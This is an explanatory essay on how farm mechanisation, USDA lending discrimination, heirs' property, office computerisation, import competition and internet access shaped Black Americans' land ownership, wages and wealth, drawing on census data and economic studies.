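The number of Black farm operators fell by 98 per cent between 1920 and 1997, from 925,708 to 18,451. The number of white operators fell by 66 per cent, from about 5.5 million to 1.9 million. These census figures, from *Farm operators in the U.S. by race, 1900 to 1997*, count everyone who ran a farm, whether they owned or rented it. The table shows Black owners and tenants separately, using figures from Banks.

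| Farmers | 1930 | 1950 | 1978 | Change, 1930–1950 | Change, 1950–1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black owners, including those who also rented land | 181,000 | 195,000 | 48,000 | +8% | −75% |
| Black tenants | 702,000 | 365,000 | 9,000 | −48% | −98% |
| All farmers who were not Black | 5,412,000 | 4,828,000 | 2,421,000 | −11% | −50% |

Only about a sixth of the fall in the number of Black farmers between 1930 and 1978 was among owners. The rest was among tenants, many of whom planters removed in the 1930s. The number of Black owners dipped in the 1930s but was higher in 1950 than in 1930, so the first tractors did not drive them out as a group. The census count of Black owners then fell by three-quarters between 1950 and 1978.

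Some farms disappeared from the census only because the Census Bureau stopped counting many very small farms, which Black farmers were more likely to run. Banks estimates that reversing the 1974 change in definition alone would have raised the number of farms counted by 15 per cent for Black farmers and 6 per cent for white farmers. With those farms added back, the decline since 1950 is still about 72 per cent for Black owners, compared with about 47 per cent for other farmers.

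### Why machines favoured larger farms

A tractor costs the same to buy whether it ploughs 40 acres or 300. Suppose a tractor and its tools cost $4,000 and last ten years, or $400 a year. A farmer who borrows the money at 5 per cent and repays it steadily also pays about $100 a year in interest. Fuel costs $2 an acre, while ploughing with mules costs $10 an acre on a farm of any size.

These prices are hypothetical, but the farm sizes in the table are real. In 1935, Black farmers' farms in the South averaged 44 acres and white farmers' averaged 131. By 1978, the averages were 77 and 321 acres.

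| Farm size | Mules, per acre | Tractor with a 5% loan, per acre | Tractor with a 10% loan, per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 acres | $10.00 | $13.36 | $15.64 |
| 77 acres | $10.00 | $8.49 | $9.79 |
| 131 acres | $10.00 | $5.82 | $6.58 |
| 321 acres | $10.00 | $3.56 | $3.87 |

With a 5 per cent loan, the tractor is cheaper than mules on farms above about 63 acres, and a 10 per cent loan raises that threshold to 75 acres. A farmer with 44 acres would therefore have to borrow for more land as well as for the machine. Without either loan, the farmer keeps paying $10 an acre while competitors' costs fall, and crop prices will probably fall too.

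Selling may then be sensible. If an acre earns $20 a year before the cost of ploughing, and the mule farmer keeps $10 of that, the acre is worth $200 to him at a 5 per cent return. A neighbour who already has a tractor would spend $2 to plough the extra acre and keep $18, so he could pay up to $360 for it. Any price between $200 and $360 leaves both better off, but the land goes to the farmer who could afford a tractor first.

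Small farmers could avoid part of this problem by sharing machines. Twenty-two Black-led cooperatives formed the Federation of Southern Cooperatives in 1967 to pool resources and keep land in Black ownership. By 1977 it had more than 130 member cooperatives, but most Black owners had already left farming.

### Lending by the Department of Agriculture

USDA lends directly to farmers who cannot get credit elsewhere, so these farmers depend on its decisions. Farmers need long-term loans for land and machinery, and many also need a loan each spring for seed and fertiliser. A spring loan is of little use if it comes too late for planting. That happened to Lucious Abrams, a Georgia farmer who later joined a lawsuit against the department, according to WHYY's *In 2022, Black farmers were persistently left behind*.

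The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1965 that discrimination had accelerated the displacement of Black farmers. It found discrimination throughout the Department of Agriculture again in 1982, and a congressional study in 1990 concluded that little had changed. In The New Republic, members of the team that produced the best-known estimate of the value of the lost land describe these investigations and argue that discrimination did more damage than machinery.

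Buying machinery on credit could lead a family to lose its farm. Norman Weathersby, a white businessman in Mississippi, sold farm equipment on credit and required Black farmers to put up their whole farms as security. A USDA official who was his friend then delayed their government loans. Without that money the farmers missed their payments, and Weathersby took their land. The Associated Press found that he acquired more than 700 Black-owned acres this way. Nobody knows how common such schemes were.

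In 1997 Black farmers sued the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) over its treatment of loan applicants between 1981 and 1996. The case, *Pigford v. Glickman*, ended in a settlement in 1999. *Removal of Unconstitutional Preferences Based on Race and Sex* (USDA, 2025) puts the settlement at over $1 billion in payments and debt relief. Congress added $1.25 billion in 2010 for people who had missed the deadline. *Black farmers fought the USDA and won* (Martin, 2026) reports that some families in Kansas have still received nothing.

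The Pigford settlement could compensate only for the last part of the decline. By 1982 the number of Black farmers had already fallen 96 per cent from its peak, and families who lost their land in the 1950s or 1960s had no claim.

A later programme compensated people for discrimination in USDA farm lending before 2021. In July 2024 the government announced payments of more than $2 billion (Ballentine 2024, *Black and minority farmers get $2 billion in payments*). More than 23,000 current or former farmers received an average of nearly $82,000, and over 20,000 people who were denied USDA loans to start farming received about $5,000 each (AgWeb, *Black and Other Minority Farmers Receive $2 Billion from USDA*). Applicants could also claim discrimination by sex, age, religion or disability, so the total does not measure compensation to Black farmers alone (USDA, *Award Distribution*).

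Congress first passed debt relief for minority farmers, but a court blocked it after a white farmer sued. The replacement was open to distressed borrowers of any race. By January 2025, USDA had spent more than $2.74 billion on it and helped over 58,000 borrowers.

The most recent available approval rates by race come from an NPR analysis, published by WHYY, of direct loan applications in 2022.

| Applications for direct loans, 2022 | Black farmers | White farmers |
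|---|---|---|
| Approved | 36% | 72% |
| Rejected | 16% | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 48% | 24% |

Withdrawals explain much of the difference. Among applications that reached a decision, the department approved about 69 per cent of those from Black farmers and 95 per cent of those from white farmers. Applicants may withdraw because the forms are difficult, an official discourages them or they find money elsewhere. The figures do not adjust for farm size, income or credit history, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to discrimination.

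Some evidence seems to conflict with this. Black farmers' share of direct loan recipients in Oklahoma in fiscal 2023 was about double their share of the state's farmers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Minority farmers disproportionately subsidized by Biden-era USDA loans, data show*. Both findings can be true, since a group with a low approval rate can still receive many loans if enough of its members apply.

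Ordinary lending rules can also exclude small farms even when loan officers are unbiased. According to USDA's *Agriculture Improvement Act of 2018 Section 5413 Report* (2024), the smallest farms often fail tests such as the ability to repay. In 1982, 47 per cent of Black-run farms sold less than $2,500 of produce, compared with 24 per cent of all farms, so the same test would have excluded a larger share of Black farmers.

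In July 2025 the US Department of Agriculture stopped giving preference to "socially disadvantaged" farmers, a category that covered racial minorities and, for loans, women. These farmers had received about $1 billion in loans in 2023, just over 21 per cent of the department's total (Clayton 2025, *USDA Ends Programs, Policies Supporting 'Socially Disadvantaged' Farmers and Ranchers*). A federal court declared such preferences unconstitutional in November 2026 (Coleman 2026, *Court Declares USDA's "Socially Disadvantaged" Farmer Preferences Unconstitutional*).

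In July 2026 a judge ordered the USDA to restore $127 million in grants that it had cancelled as discriminatory. One of the recipients, a farmers' cooperative, had planned to buy land and equipment (Wright (2026), in *Judge Orders USDA to Restore $127 Million in Federal Grants to Farmers*).

USDA also took down its loan data for socially disadvantaged farmers, which makes it harder to check whether the gap in approval rates has changed. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Department of Agriculture Preferences for "Socially Disadvantaged" Groups* (2026) that a law requiring USDA to publish yearly participation figures for these farmers is constitutional.

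### Land that belongs to all the heirs

When a farmer dies without a will, the farm usually passes to all the heirs together and becomes what lawyers call heirs' property. Each heir owns a share of the whole farm rather than a particular field. If a farmer with 40 acres leaves four children, and each of them leaves four children, the farm has sixteen owners after two generations, each with a share equivalent to 2.5 acres.

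A bank that lends against land needs to be able to sell it if the borrower doesn't repay, so it normally wants every owner to sign. If sixteen cousins own a farm together and one has moved to Detroit and lost touch, the cousin who runs the farm may be unable to borrow against the land to buy a tractor. The family can therefore have almost no access to credit even if its land is valuable.

Joint ownership also makes the land easier to lose. Any owner can ask a court to divide the land, and the court may order a sale if it cannot do so fairly. A speculator who buys one relative's share gains the same right and can then bid for the whole farm at auction. The Poultry Site's *Study finds US black farmers lost $326 bln worth of land* (2022) reports that the researchers who valued the lost land identified such forced sales as one cause of the loss.

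This problem can affect families of any race, but it probably did more harm to Black owners because they had fewer other ways to borrow and many of their heirs had moved north. USDA lends money to help heirs settle who owns a farm, but the Justice Department considers the loan programme's preferences for socially disadvantaged farmers unconstitutional.

### Small farms and better pay

Many small farms earned so little that their owners would have had good reason to leave farming even without discrimination. In 1979, farms that sold less than $20,000 of produce earned an average of $969 in cash after expenses, and Black-run farms of that size earned $284. Families on these farms lived mainly on wages from other jobs and on pensions.

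Young people saw that they could earn more elsewhere. In 1978 there were 37 Black farmers aged 65 or over for every 10 under 35, while among white farmers the two groups were equal in size. In Banks's view, technology had probably affected Black farmers no differently from other small farmers with limited resources. Black farmers suffered more, on this view, because so many of them were tenants or grew cotton and tobacco.

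If the number of Black owners had fallen by half after 1950, as the number of other farmers did, about 98,000 would have remained in 1978. Only about 48,000 did. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the loss would have happened if Black owners had declined at the same rate as other farmers, and the other third needs another explanation.

The unexplained part in that calculation may be larger than a third, because the comparison group includes tenants, who usually left faster than owners. But other farmers had bigger farms on average, and a comparison with small white farms alone might leave less unexplained.

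Farm size depends partly on credit. A Black owner who was refused a loan in 1945 could still have had a small farm in 1960, and it could have failed because it was too small. A study that compared only farms of equal size would count that failure as an effect of farm size and miss the loan refusal that kept the farm small.

The evidence on debt is also hard to interpret. In 1979, 36 per cent of Black farmers in the South had farm debts, compared with 47 per cent of white farmers, and their debts were smaller relative to their assets. Banks attributes this mostly to Black farmers being older and having smaller farms, since older farmers tend to cut back. Lenders turning Black farmers away would also produce this pattern.

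Timing does not settle what caused the loss of Black-owned land either, because mechanical pickers, better-paid city jobs and reprisals against Black farmers who supported civil rights all spread in the South in the 1950s and 1960s. The historian Pete Daniel, cited in the New Republic article, argues that officials used USDA programmes to punish civil rights activity after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954.

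Researchers could better separate the causes by using records of individual farms to follow Black and white owners in the same county who started with similar land, crops, ages and debts. If the Black owners left farming at the same rate as the white owners, small farms and outside wages would explain most of the decline. If they left faster mainly where local loan officers approved few Black applicants, credit would be the likelier cause. Researchers would also need loan files that include withdrawn applications, though these would still omit farmers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

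Land deeds could show whether an owner sold voluntarily, lost the farm to a lender or had to accept a court-ordered sale, and they would also record the price. An owner who sold at full market price and took a better job probably gained, while one who lost the land at a foreclosure auction may have lost a lifetime's savings.

### The $326 billion estimate

Francis, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *Black Land Loss*, estimate that the land Black farmers lost between 1920 and 1997 would be worth about $326 billion today. They used acreage and land prices from the farm census in 17 states and valued each loss at the prices of the time. They then added interest up to 2020, at a rate based on past returns from farmland. In simplified form, the calculation is

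$$V = \sum_t A_t P_t (1+r)^{2020-t}$$

A is the number of acres lost by census year t, P is the price per acre that year, and r is the yearly return.

According to Banks, Black farmers owned nearly 12 million fewer acres in 1978 than in 1920, and land and buildings on Black-run farms in the South were worth about $900 an acre in 1978. At that value, the lost land was worth about $10.8 billion in 1978 dollars.

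| Yearly return after 1978 | Value of the $10.8 billion in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 4% | $56 billion |
| 6% | $125 billion |
| 8% | $274 billion |
| 8.5% | about $330 billion |

The check leaves out income lost before 1978, so Francis and colleagues could reach their total with a rate below 8.5 per cent. Francis has given a range of $259 billion to $385 billion.

The return on farmland includes the crops or rent it produces as well as the rise in its price. Compounding the full return assumes that families would have reinvested all of that income for decades. Most small farmers would have spent much of it on living costs. They still lost that income, but the wealth missing today is closer to the land's current price.

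The method also appears to count the full value of every lost acre as lost wealth, without subtracting what sellers received. A family that sold its land and bought a house in Chicago lost wealth only if it had to sell for less than the land was worth or if the house later gained less value than the land.

Treating the whole $326 billion as damage from discrimination assumes that Black farmers would otherwise have lost no land, which seems unlikely when so many farmers of every race were leaving. But a racial group keeps its land if those who leave sell to others in the group, and white farmers could usually sell to white neighbours. If the 48,000 Black owners who remained in 1978 had bought out the others, each would have owned about 310 acres, close to the average size of a white-run farm in the South. They would have needed a great deal of credit to buy that land.

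The acreage is uncertain too. The 1920 county tables recorded how much land Black farmers worked but not how much they owned, so Francis and colleagues estimated ownership from national proportions. The farm census also missed some Black-owned land. A USDA survey in 1988 found that Black families owned 2 million acres of farmland, and a similar survey in 1999 found almost 8 million. If the higher figure is right, the true loss was much smaller than estimated, but Francis and colleagues find that figure hard to reconcile with reports of continuing losses.

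Some families kept their land after they stopped farming. In 1978, Black owners who did not farm held 3.1 million acres of farmland, which the census of farmers did not count as theirs. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out land lost before 1920 and the very high prices developers later paid for land in places such as Hilton Head, South Carolina.

Dividing $326 billion equally among all Black families would raise their median wealth from $21,000 to $37,000, according to the article in The New Republic. It would have much less effect on the gap in average wealth. Adding $16,000 to the Urban Institute's 2025 average for Black families would lower the white-to-Black ratio from about 7.0 to 6.6 and close about 1 per cent of the gap in dollars.

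In 1979 the average white farmer in the South had $171,000 in farm wealth after debts and the average Black farmer had $71,000, a ratio of 2.4. These figures cover only people who were still farming, so they do not show how wealthy those who had left would have been if they had stayed. They suggest, though, that Black families who could keep their land and pay for machinery were much closer in wealth to white farmers in the South than Black Americans were to white Americans overall.

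## Computers in offices and factories after 1980

By 1980 very few Black Americans still farmed, and most Black families depended on wages. Those wages had been catching up with white wages for two decades. *Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) reports that, among men of similar age and education, Black men earned about a third less than white men in 1960 and about 18 per cent less in 1980. The gap then stopped closing, and in 2018 it was about the same size as in 1980.

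The stall is hard to explain because Black workers' education kept improving. Black men had about two and a half fewer years of schooling than white men in 1960 but only about half a year fewer in 2010 (Gould 2018, *Torn Apart?*). Computers spread through offices and factories over the same decades and may explain part of the stall.

Computers follow instructions written in advance, so they can take over tasks with fixed rules, such as adding up a payroll, filing records or repeating one movement on an assembly line. As computers became cheaper, employers needed fewer people for this work. They needed more people for analytic work, such as engineering and management, because computers made those workers more productive. Cleaning and driving changed less, since programmers could not reduce them to simple rules. Economists call this pattern routine-biased technological change. Most of the jobs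 it eliminated were in the lower middle of the pay scale.

### Black men moved into routine jobs

To find out which jobs were most exposed, Dicandia (2026), in *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps*, uses a formula from the economists David Autor and David Dorn:

$$RTI = \ln R - \ln A - \ln M$$

R is a job's score for routine tasks, such as working to set standards. A is its score for analytic tasks, such as planning and quantitative reasoning, and M is its score for coordinating hands, feet and eyes. The scores come from the 1977 edition of a government handbook of occupations. If a bookkeeper scores 8 for routine tasks, 2 for analytic tasks and 1 for coordination, the formula gives 1.39. An engineer with scores of 8, 8 and 2 gets −0.69. Both jobs demand precision, but the engineer's also demands a lot of analysis.

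Dicandia counts the third of occupations with the highest scores for routine work as routine-intensive. These include typists, bank tellers, file clerks and butchers. They also include pharmacists, so a high score does not always mean low pay or a shrinking occupation.

Between 1980 and 2000, the share of white men in routine occupations fell from 23 to 19 per cent, while the share of Black men rose. Under the standard theory, every group should have left routine work, though perhaps at different rates. Many of these jobs had paid decent, mid-range wages, so Black men were gaining access to them just as the jobs' prospects worsened.

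Black men with no more than a high school diploma account for the rise. Among men who had been to college, both groups left routine work, but at different speeds. The rise occurred in every age group of Black men and was largest among the youngest, which makes it less likely that imprisonment distorted the result. Wage surveys leave out prisoners, and the share of Black men in prison rose from about 1 to 4 per cent over these two decades. But if the absence of young prisoners from the surveys had produced the pattern, the young men still in them should not show the largest increase.

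### Fairer pay and an unchanged gap

Dicandia then splits the wage gap into a part that comes from differences in jobs, schooling and other characteristics, and a part that comes from unequal pay for the same characteristics:

$$\bar w_W - \bar w_B = (X_W - X_B)\beta_W + X_B(\beta_W - \beta_B)$$

X stands for a group's characteristics, such as the share of its workers in each occupation, and β for the pay associated with each characteristic. In the invented example below, half of white men and a quarter of Black men have professional jobs, and the rest are clerks.

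| Hourly pay | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White clerks and professionals | $10 and $20 | $10 and $30 |
| Black clerks and professionals | $9 and $18 | $10 and $30 |
| Average for white men | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Average for Black men | $11.25 | $15.00 |
| Gap due to different jobs | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Gap due to unequal pay in the same job | $1.25 | $0 |
| Total gap as a share of white pay | 25% | 25% |

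Unequal pay within each job has disappeared, but the overall pay gap is still 25 per cent because professional pay has risen and white men hold more of the professional jobs.

The pattern was similar between 1980 and 2000. Dicandia repeats the calculation for men at each point of the wage distribution. Over most of the distribution, pay became more equal between Black and white men with the same characteristics, which narrowed the wage gap. Rising Black education also narrowed it in the lower half. Occupational changes widened the gap, partly because pay in those occupations changed and partly because Black and white men moved into different ones. Those moves noticeably widened the gap only in clerical work, the most routine of the job groups.

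Among men, the total gap narrowed in the lower half of the pay distribution, widened in the upper half and hardly changed in the middle. The average gap stayed flat despite these changes.

Local differences support the link to routine work. In the third of local labour markets with the most routine jobs in 1980, the gap narrowed only for the lowest-paid 40 per cent of workers, compared with the lowest-paid 60 per cent elsewhere. But these places differed in other ways too, and some of those with many routine factory jobs probably faced more competition from imports.

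### How employers judge ability

Dicandia explains the opposite movements with a model in which employers judge Black applicants' ability less accurately than white applicants'. An employer sees an imperfect sign of ability, such as an interview score, and combines it with the average for all workers:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

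Here μ is average ability, s is the score, σ² is the true variation in ability and σ²ᵣ is the error in scores for racial group r. When a group's scores have more error, λ is smaller and the employer gives those scores less weight, which economists call statistical discrimination.

Suppose average ability is 100 for both groups, and employers give a white applicant's score a weight of one half and a Black applicant's a weight of one quarter. A score of 120 then produces an estimated ability of 110 for the white applicant and 105 for the Black applicant. If analytic jobs go to people with estimates above 112, a white applicant needs a score above 124 and a Black applicant needs one above 148.

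In the model, manual jobs pay everyone the same, routine jobs pay somewhat more for ability, and analytic jobs pay much more for it. Computers make ability matter less in routine jobs. Dicandia's example is desktop publishing software, which let people without a typographer's training set type. Routine jobs therefore become more attractive to manual workers and less attractive to the most able routine workers.

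The next table continues the example, with a standard deviation of 15 for true ability. Routine jobs at first attract people with estimates between 98 and 112, and later those between 97 and 110.

| Share of each group | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Move from manual to routine jobs | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Move from routine to analytic jobs | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Change in routine share, in percentage points | −0.7 | +1.4 |

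Employers' estimates of Black men's ability cluster around the average, so many fall near the lower boundary and few near the upper one. The same technology therefore moves Black men into routine work and white men out of it, even though the two groups are equally able.

The result depends on the numbers used, and with other boundaries both groups would move in the same direction. Dicandia built the model to fit the pattern and does not measure how accurately employers judged workers. The basic version also wrongly predicts that white men are more likely than Black men to do manual work, and it leaves out what employers learn about workers after hiring them.

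### The rising price of analytic work

Hurst and colleagues give more weight to jobs that few Black men held in the first place. In 1960, 3 per cent of Black male graduates and 14 per cent of white male graduates worked as engineers. White graduates are still twice as likely to be engineers. In sales, the shares went from 2 and 12 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent for both groups by 2018.

Hurst and colleagues scored more than 300 occupations on how much they require analysis (as in engineering), contact with other people (as in sales), routine tasks and manual tasks. Between 1960 and 2018, the racial gap in contact tasks almost disappeared, but the gap in analytic tasks barely changed.

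"Task-Based Discrimination" argues that the gap between Black and white workers in contact tasks, which involve dealing with people, mainly reflects prejudice, because prejudiced customers and colleagues can most easily keep Black workers out of jobs with these tasks. In 1980 this gap was largest in the states where white residents expressed the most prejudice in surveys. The gap in analytic tasks was almost unrelated to prejudice.

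The economists then estimated a model of how men choose occupations. In the model, the extra pay for analytic tasks rose by about a third between 1980 and 2018, while the extra pay for routine tasks hardly changed. The table shows how this affected the racial wage gap in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small.

| Effect on the wage gap | 1960–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
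| Changing pay for tasks | almost none | widened it by 7.0 |
| Falling racial barriers | narrowed it by about 20 | narrowed it by 5.4 |

Higher pay for analytic work widened the gap partly because fewer Black men did this work. Those who did also gained less from it, because their skills differed or employers paid them less for the same skills.

Tests taken in adolescence suggest that differences in skills account for about half of the barrier in analytic work. The gap in average cognitive test scores between Black and white men was about one standard deviation in a group first surveyed in 1979 and about 0.6 in a group first surveyed in 1997. Hurst and colleagues attribute such gaps to past discrimination and unequal schooling, not to innate differences. The estimate of one half is uncertain, partly because the tests may not predict earnings equally well for both races.

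The figure of 5.4 also needs caution, because almost all of it comes from a general term in the model that captures whatever the four kinds of task cannot explain. Less discrimination would show up in that term, but so would better schools or changes in the minimum wage.

A simpler calculation supports the figure of 7.0. Hurst and colleagues used white men's pay for each task and level of education to predict what Black and white men would earn at the same rates. The predicted gap widened by about 5 log points from 1980 to 2018, but it stayed roughly constant when they held the pay for tasks at its 1980 level.

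Regional differences also fit this explanation. After 1980, the actual wage gap narrowed by about 1 log point in the South and widened by about 7 elsewhere. Prejudice started higher in the South and fell more there. The share of white people who opposed interracial marriage fell from more than half in the 1970s to about a fifth in the early 2000s in the South, and from about 30 to 10 per cent in other regions.

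### Where the two explanations differ

Both studies find that unequal treatment declined after 1980, but that changes in the value of different jobs offset much of the benefit. They differ on which jobs mattered most, with Dicandia emphasising clerical work and men with little education, and Hurst and colleagues emphasising well-paid analytic work. Both could be right, since the gap changed differently at the top and bottom of the wage distribution.

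The right remedy depends on the explanation. Better information about individual workers at the hiring stage should help if employers misjudge Black applicants, but it would help less if the main barriers are unequal schooling and unequal pay in analytic jobs.

Findings on routine work also seem to conflict. Hurst and colleagues find little change in the racial gap in routine tasks after 1980. *Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century* (Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) finds that routine manual work declined at a similar rate for Black and white workers.

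The three studies measure routine work differently. Hurst and colleagues score civil engineers well above average for routine tasks because their work demands precision, whereas Dicandia's formula also counts their analytic work. Gray and colleagues focus on dexterity, which matters more on a factory floor than in an office. So Black men moved into jobs made up mostly of routine tasks, especially office jobs, but not into every kind of routine work.

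None of the three studies records which employers bought computers. Their conclusions about the effect of technology are based on changes in jobs and pay, which could also have had other causes.

### Careers and generations since 1900

Gray and colleagues traced the racial gap in tasks back to 1900 by matching census occupations with government descriptions of each job. They ranked jobs from 0 to 100 on physical, routine manual and analytic work. Black workers' jobs ranked at least 10 points higher than white workers' jobs for physical work in 1900, and 20 points higher in 1940. Black workers' jobs did not become as physically light as white workers' jobs had been in 1900 until 1960.

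Most of the progress in closing the gaps between Black and white men's work came between 1940 and 1980, when the gap in routine manual work closed and the gaps in physical and analytic work shrank by more than half. Progress then stalled, as did wages. Analytic work paid the most throughout the period with wage data, 1940 to 2021. If Black men now did the same mix of tasks as white men, the racial wage gap would be about 20 per cent smaller. Before 1970, the same change would have cut the gap by up to half.

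These comparisons do not show what happened to individuals, so Gray and colleagues also followed men over ten-year periods, using linked census records for the years before the Second World War and a long-running household survey for the years since 1968. In 1940, Black men ranked about 20 points lower for analytic work than white men who had started the decade at the same rank. That is roughly the difference in rank between a watchman and a farm labourer. In recent decades the difference between Black and white men has been about 10 points.

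The effect of computers depends most on where men went when they left routine manual work. Both before 1940 and in recent decades, white men more often moved up into analytic jobs, while Black men more often moved down into physical ones. Black men in routine manual work are even more likely to move into physical jobs now than they were before 1940. Losing the same number of routine jobs can therefore harm Black men more than white men.

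Differences in education explain some of these moves. The figures cover only men who had an occupation at both dates. Black men were slightly more likely to have no occupation ten years later, so the full difference is probably larger.

Black and white men whose fathers did similar jobs now have more equal jobs themselves. Before the war, the Black men were far more likely to do physical work. Most of this difference disappeared in the 1960s and 1970s. Gaps may remain in physical and analytic work, but the modern sample is too small to be sure.

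### Other causes of the stall

The minimum wage helps explain the earlier progress. In 1967 the federal minimum began to cover farms, restaurants, hospitals and other services that employed nearly a third of Black workers. Derenoncourt and Montialoux, in *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, estimate that this expansion accounts for more than a fifth of the fall in the racial earnings gap between 1965 and 1980. Expanding coverage brings a large gain only once, which may be one reason progress slowed. But a weaker minimum wage cannot easily explain the stall after 1980, because the gap kept narrowing among the low-paid men it affects most.

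Schooling also contributed to the earlier progress. Derenoncourt and Montialoux cite estimates that better schools for Black children explain 15 to 20 per cent of the narrowing and extra years of schooling another 20 to 25 per cent. After 1980, Black men continued to catch up in years of schooling, but the gap in college graduation grew, and so did the extra pay graduates earned. Hurst and colleagues find that this rise in graduates' pay widened the overall wage gap about as much as the rising price of analytic tasks did.

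The stall began closer in time to the rise in competition from Japan than to the spread of computers. The median earnings of Black men rose from 52 per cent of white men's in 1962 to 70 per cent in 1976, then fell to 61 per cent by 1984. The fall began before most offices had personal computers. Between 1975 and 1986, Japanese goods rose from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent of American spending on manufactured goods.

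In *Stalled Racial Progress and Japanese Trade in the 1970s and 1980s*, Batistich and Bond (2023) compared areas whose industries faced more and less competition from Japan. In their 2019 working version, they found that this competition reduced Black employment in manufacturing but not total manufacturing employment, because factories hired more white workers. Black men who had not finished high school lost jobs, while college graduates, most of them white, gained them. Nearly all the displaced Black workers left the labour force.

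In the final version of their paper, Batistich and Bond find that the difference between the areas most and least exposed to Japanese imports equals 78 to 96 per cent of the relative fall in Black median earnings. This compares the sizes of the two changes and does not mean that imports caused nearly all of the national decline. Technology may also have contributed, since factories facing Japanese competition hired more engineers and better-educated production workers, as a factory installing computers would.

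The loss of factory jobs had many causes, including imports and automation. Between 1960 and 2010, the share of white men working in manufacturing fell from 28 to 14 per cent, and the share of Black men fell from 21 to 10 per cent. Gould compares cities and estimates that the decline lowered Black men's wages by about 13 per cent and widened the racial gap in men's employment by 3.4 percentage points. These figures can't be added to the estimates for computers or imports, because all three may reflect some of the same job losses.

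Many factory jobs were also union jobs. In 1983 unions represented 31.7 per cent of Black workers, and Black workers have since lost union jobs faster than white workers, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *African American workers are hurt more by the decline in union and manufacturing jobs*. But union decline doesn't explain the other findings. Hurst and colleagues find nearly the same trends in tasks when they exclude heavily unionised industries, and Batistich and Bond find little evidence that unions account for the unequal effect of imports.

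Imprisonment harms later earnings, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The prison boom and black-white economic inequality* cautions that its exact contribution to the stall is hard to measure. Imprisonment also makes the wage figures look too favorable, because when low-paid men go to prison or stop looking for work, the average wage of those still working rises even if nobody gets a raise. Batistich and Bond cite research by Patrick Bayer and Kerwin Charles that includes men without earnings. By that measure, Black men lost ground after 1970, and the racial gap in median earnings returned to its 1950 level.

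### Women, Hispanic workers and Asian workers

The studies by Dicandia and by Hurst and colleagues include only men. Women held most of the secretarial and typing jobs that rank highest on Dicandia's measure, so both studies leave out many of the workers whose jobs computers changed most directly. Women's employment also rose rapidly in these decades, which makes it harder to compare their average wages over time.

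Gould's study attributes a rise of 8 percentage points in Black women's poverty rate to the decline of manufacturing since 1960, and finds larger effects on Black women than on white women. Some of the harm was indirect, because when fewer men had steady jobs, fewer women married and more raised children on one income.

The studies cited here do not provide comparable evidence for Hispanic or Asian workers. Hurst and colleagues exclude Hispanic men, and the other studies compare only Black and white workers. Immigration would complicate any estimate, because a large share of the Hispanic and Asian workers of 2018 were neither in the 1980 workforce nor children of people who were.

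### From wages to wealth

A rough calculation shows how much the stall could have cost Black families in savings. Suppose a white man earns $60,000 a year and a Black man earns 18 per cent less, or about $49,100. Closing that gap would give the Black man another $10,900 a year, and if he saved 5 per cent of that, he would put aside about $540. The table assumes a return of 3 per cent above inflation and one such earner in every Black family. It adds the result to average Black family wealth in 2025, which the Urban Institute put at $242,500.

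| Years without a wage gap | Extra wealth | White-to-Black wealth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | $14,600 | 6.6 |
| 40 | $41,000 | 6.0 |

Forty years of equal pay would lower the ratio by about a seventh but close only about 3 per cent of the dollar gap.

Computers could have caused only part of that loss. Removing the 7 log points that Hurst and colleagues attribute to changing pay for tasks would add between $4,800 and $13,400 to each family's wealth, and even that range overstates the effect, which built up gradually. Gains on technology shares probably did more to raise the wealth ratio than wages did.

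The calculation also leaves out families who lost a wage altogether and would have struggled to get a mortgage. Gould finds that the decline of manufacturing lowered house values for both races and widened the racial gaps in house values and home ownership. A Black family that owned a house near a closing factory could therefore lose part of its wealth even if nobody in the family worked there.

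## The internet: access, online markets and lending

Computers changed office and factory jobs whether or not the workers owned one, but to use the internet at home, a family had to buy a computer and pay for a connection. In the 1990s, Black families were much less likely than white families to have either. Later, the internet let people rent rooms and borrow money through a website instead of dealing with someone who saw their face. Whether this reduced discrimination depended on what the website showed and which decisions the company left to people.

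### From home computers to smartphones

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, found in *Household Access* that 46.6 per cent of white households and 23.2 per cent of Black households had a computer in 1998. The gap had grown from 16.8 percentage points in 1994 to 23.4, even though Black households were twice as likely to own a computer as they had been in 1994. The gap in home internet access grew from 13.5 to 18.6 points in one year, and the agency called it a "racial ravine".

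Internet access grew that year by 45 per cent among Black households and 41 per cent among white households, so white households went from about 2.75 times as likely as Black households to be online to 2.66 times. As with wealth, the absolute gap widened while the ratio fell slightly.

Low incomes explain only part of the difference. Among two-parent households earning less than $35,000, white families were nearly three times as likely as Black families to have internet access. Wealth may explain some of the rest, since a family with savings can buy a computer more easily than one with the same income but no savings.

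Almost everyone is now online. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 97 per cent of white adults and 93 per cent of Black adults say they use the internet, compared with 53 and 38 per cent in 2000. The remaining gaps are in the kind of connection and device. *New NTIA Data Show 13 Million More Internet Users in the U.S* (Goldberg, 2024) reports who used a device larger than a phone. The table combines these figures with the 1998 figures.

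| Percentage with each kind of access | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet at home, households, 1998 | 29.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 36.0 |
| Any internet use, adults, 2026 | 97 | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| Home broadband, adults, 2026 | 82 | 72 | 70 | 81 |
| Smartphone but no home broadband, adults, 2026 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 16 |
| Used a desktop, laptop or tablet, ages 3 and over, 2023 | 72 | 62 | 54 | 71 |

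Pew's figures for Asian adults cover English speakers only, so they may overstate access in that group.

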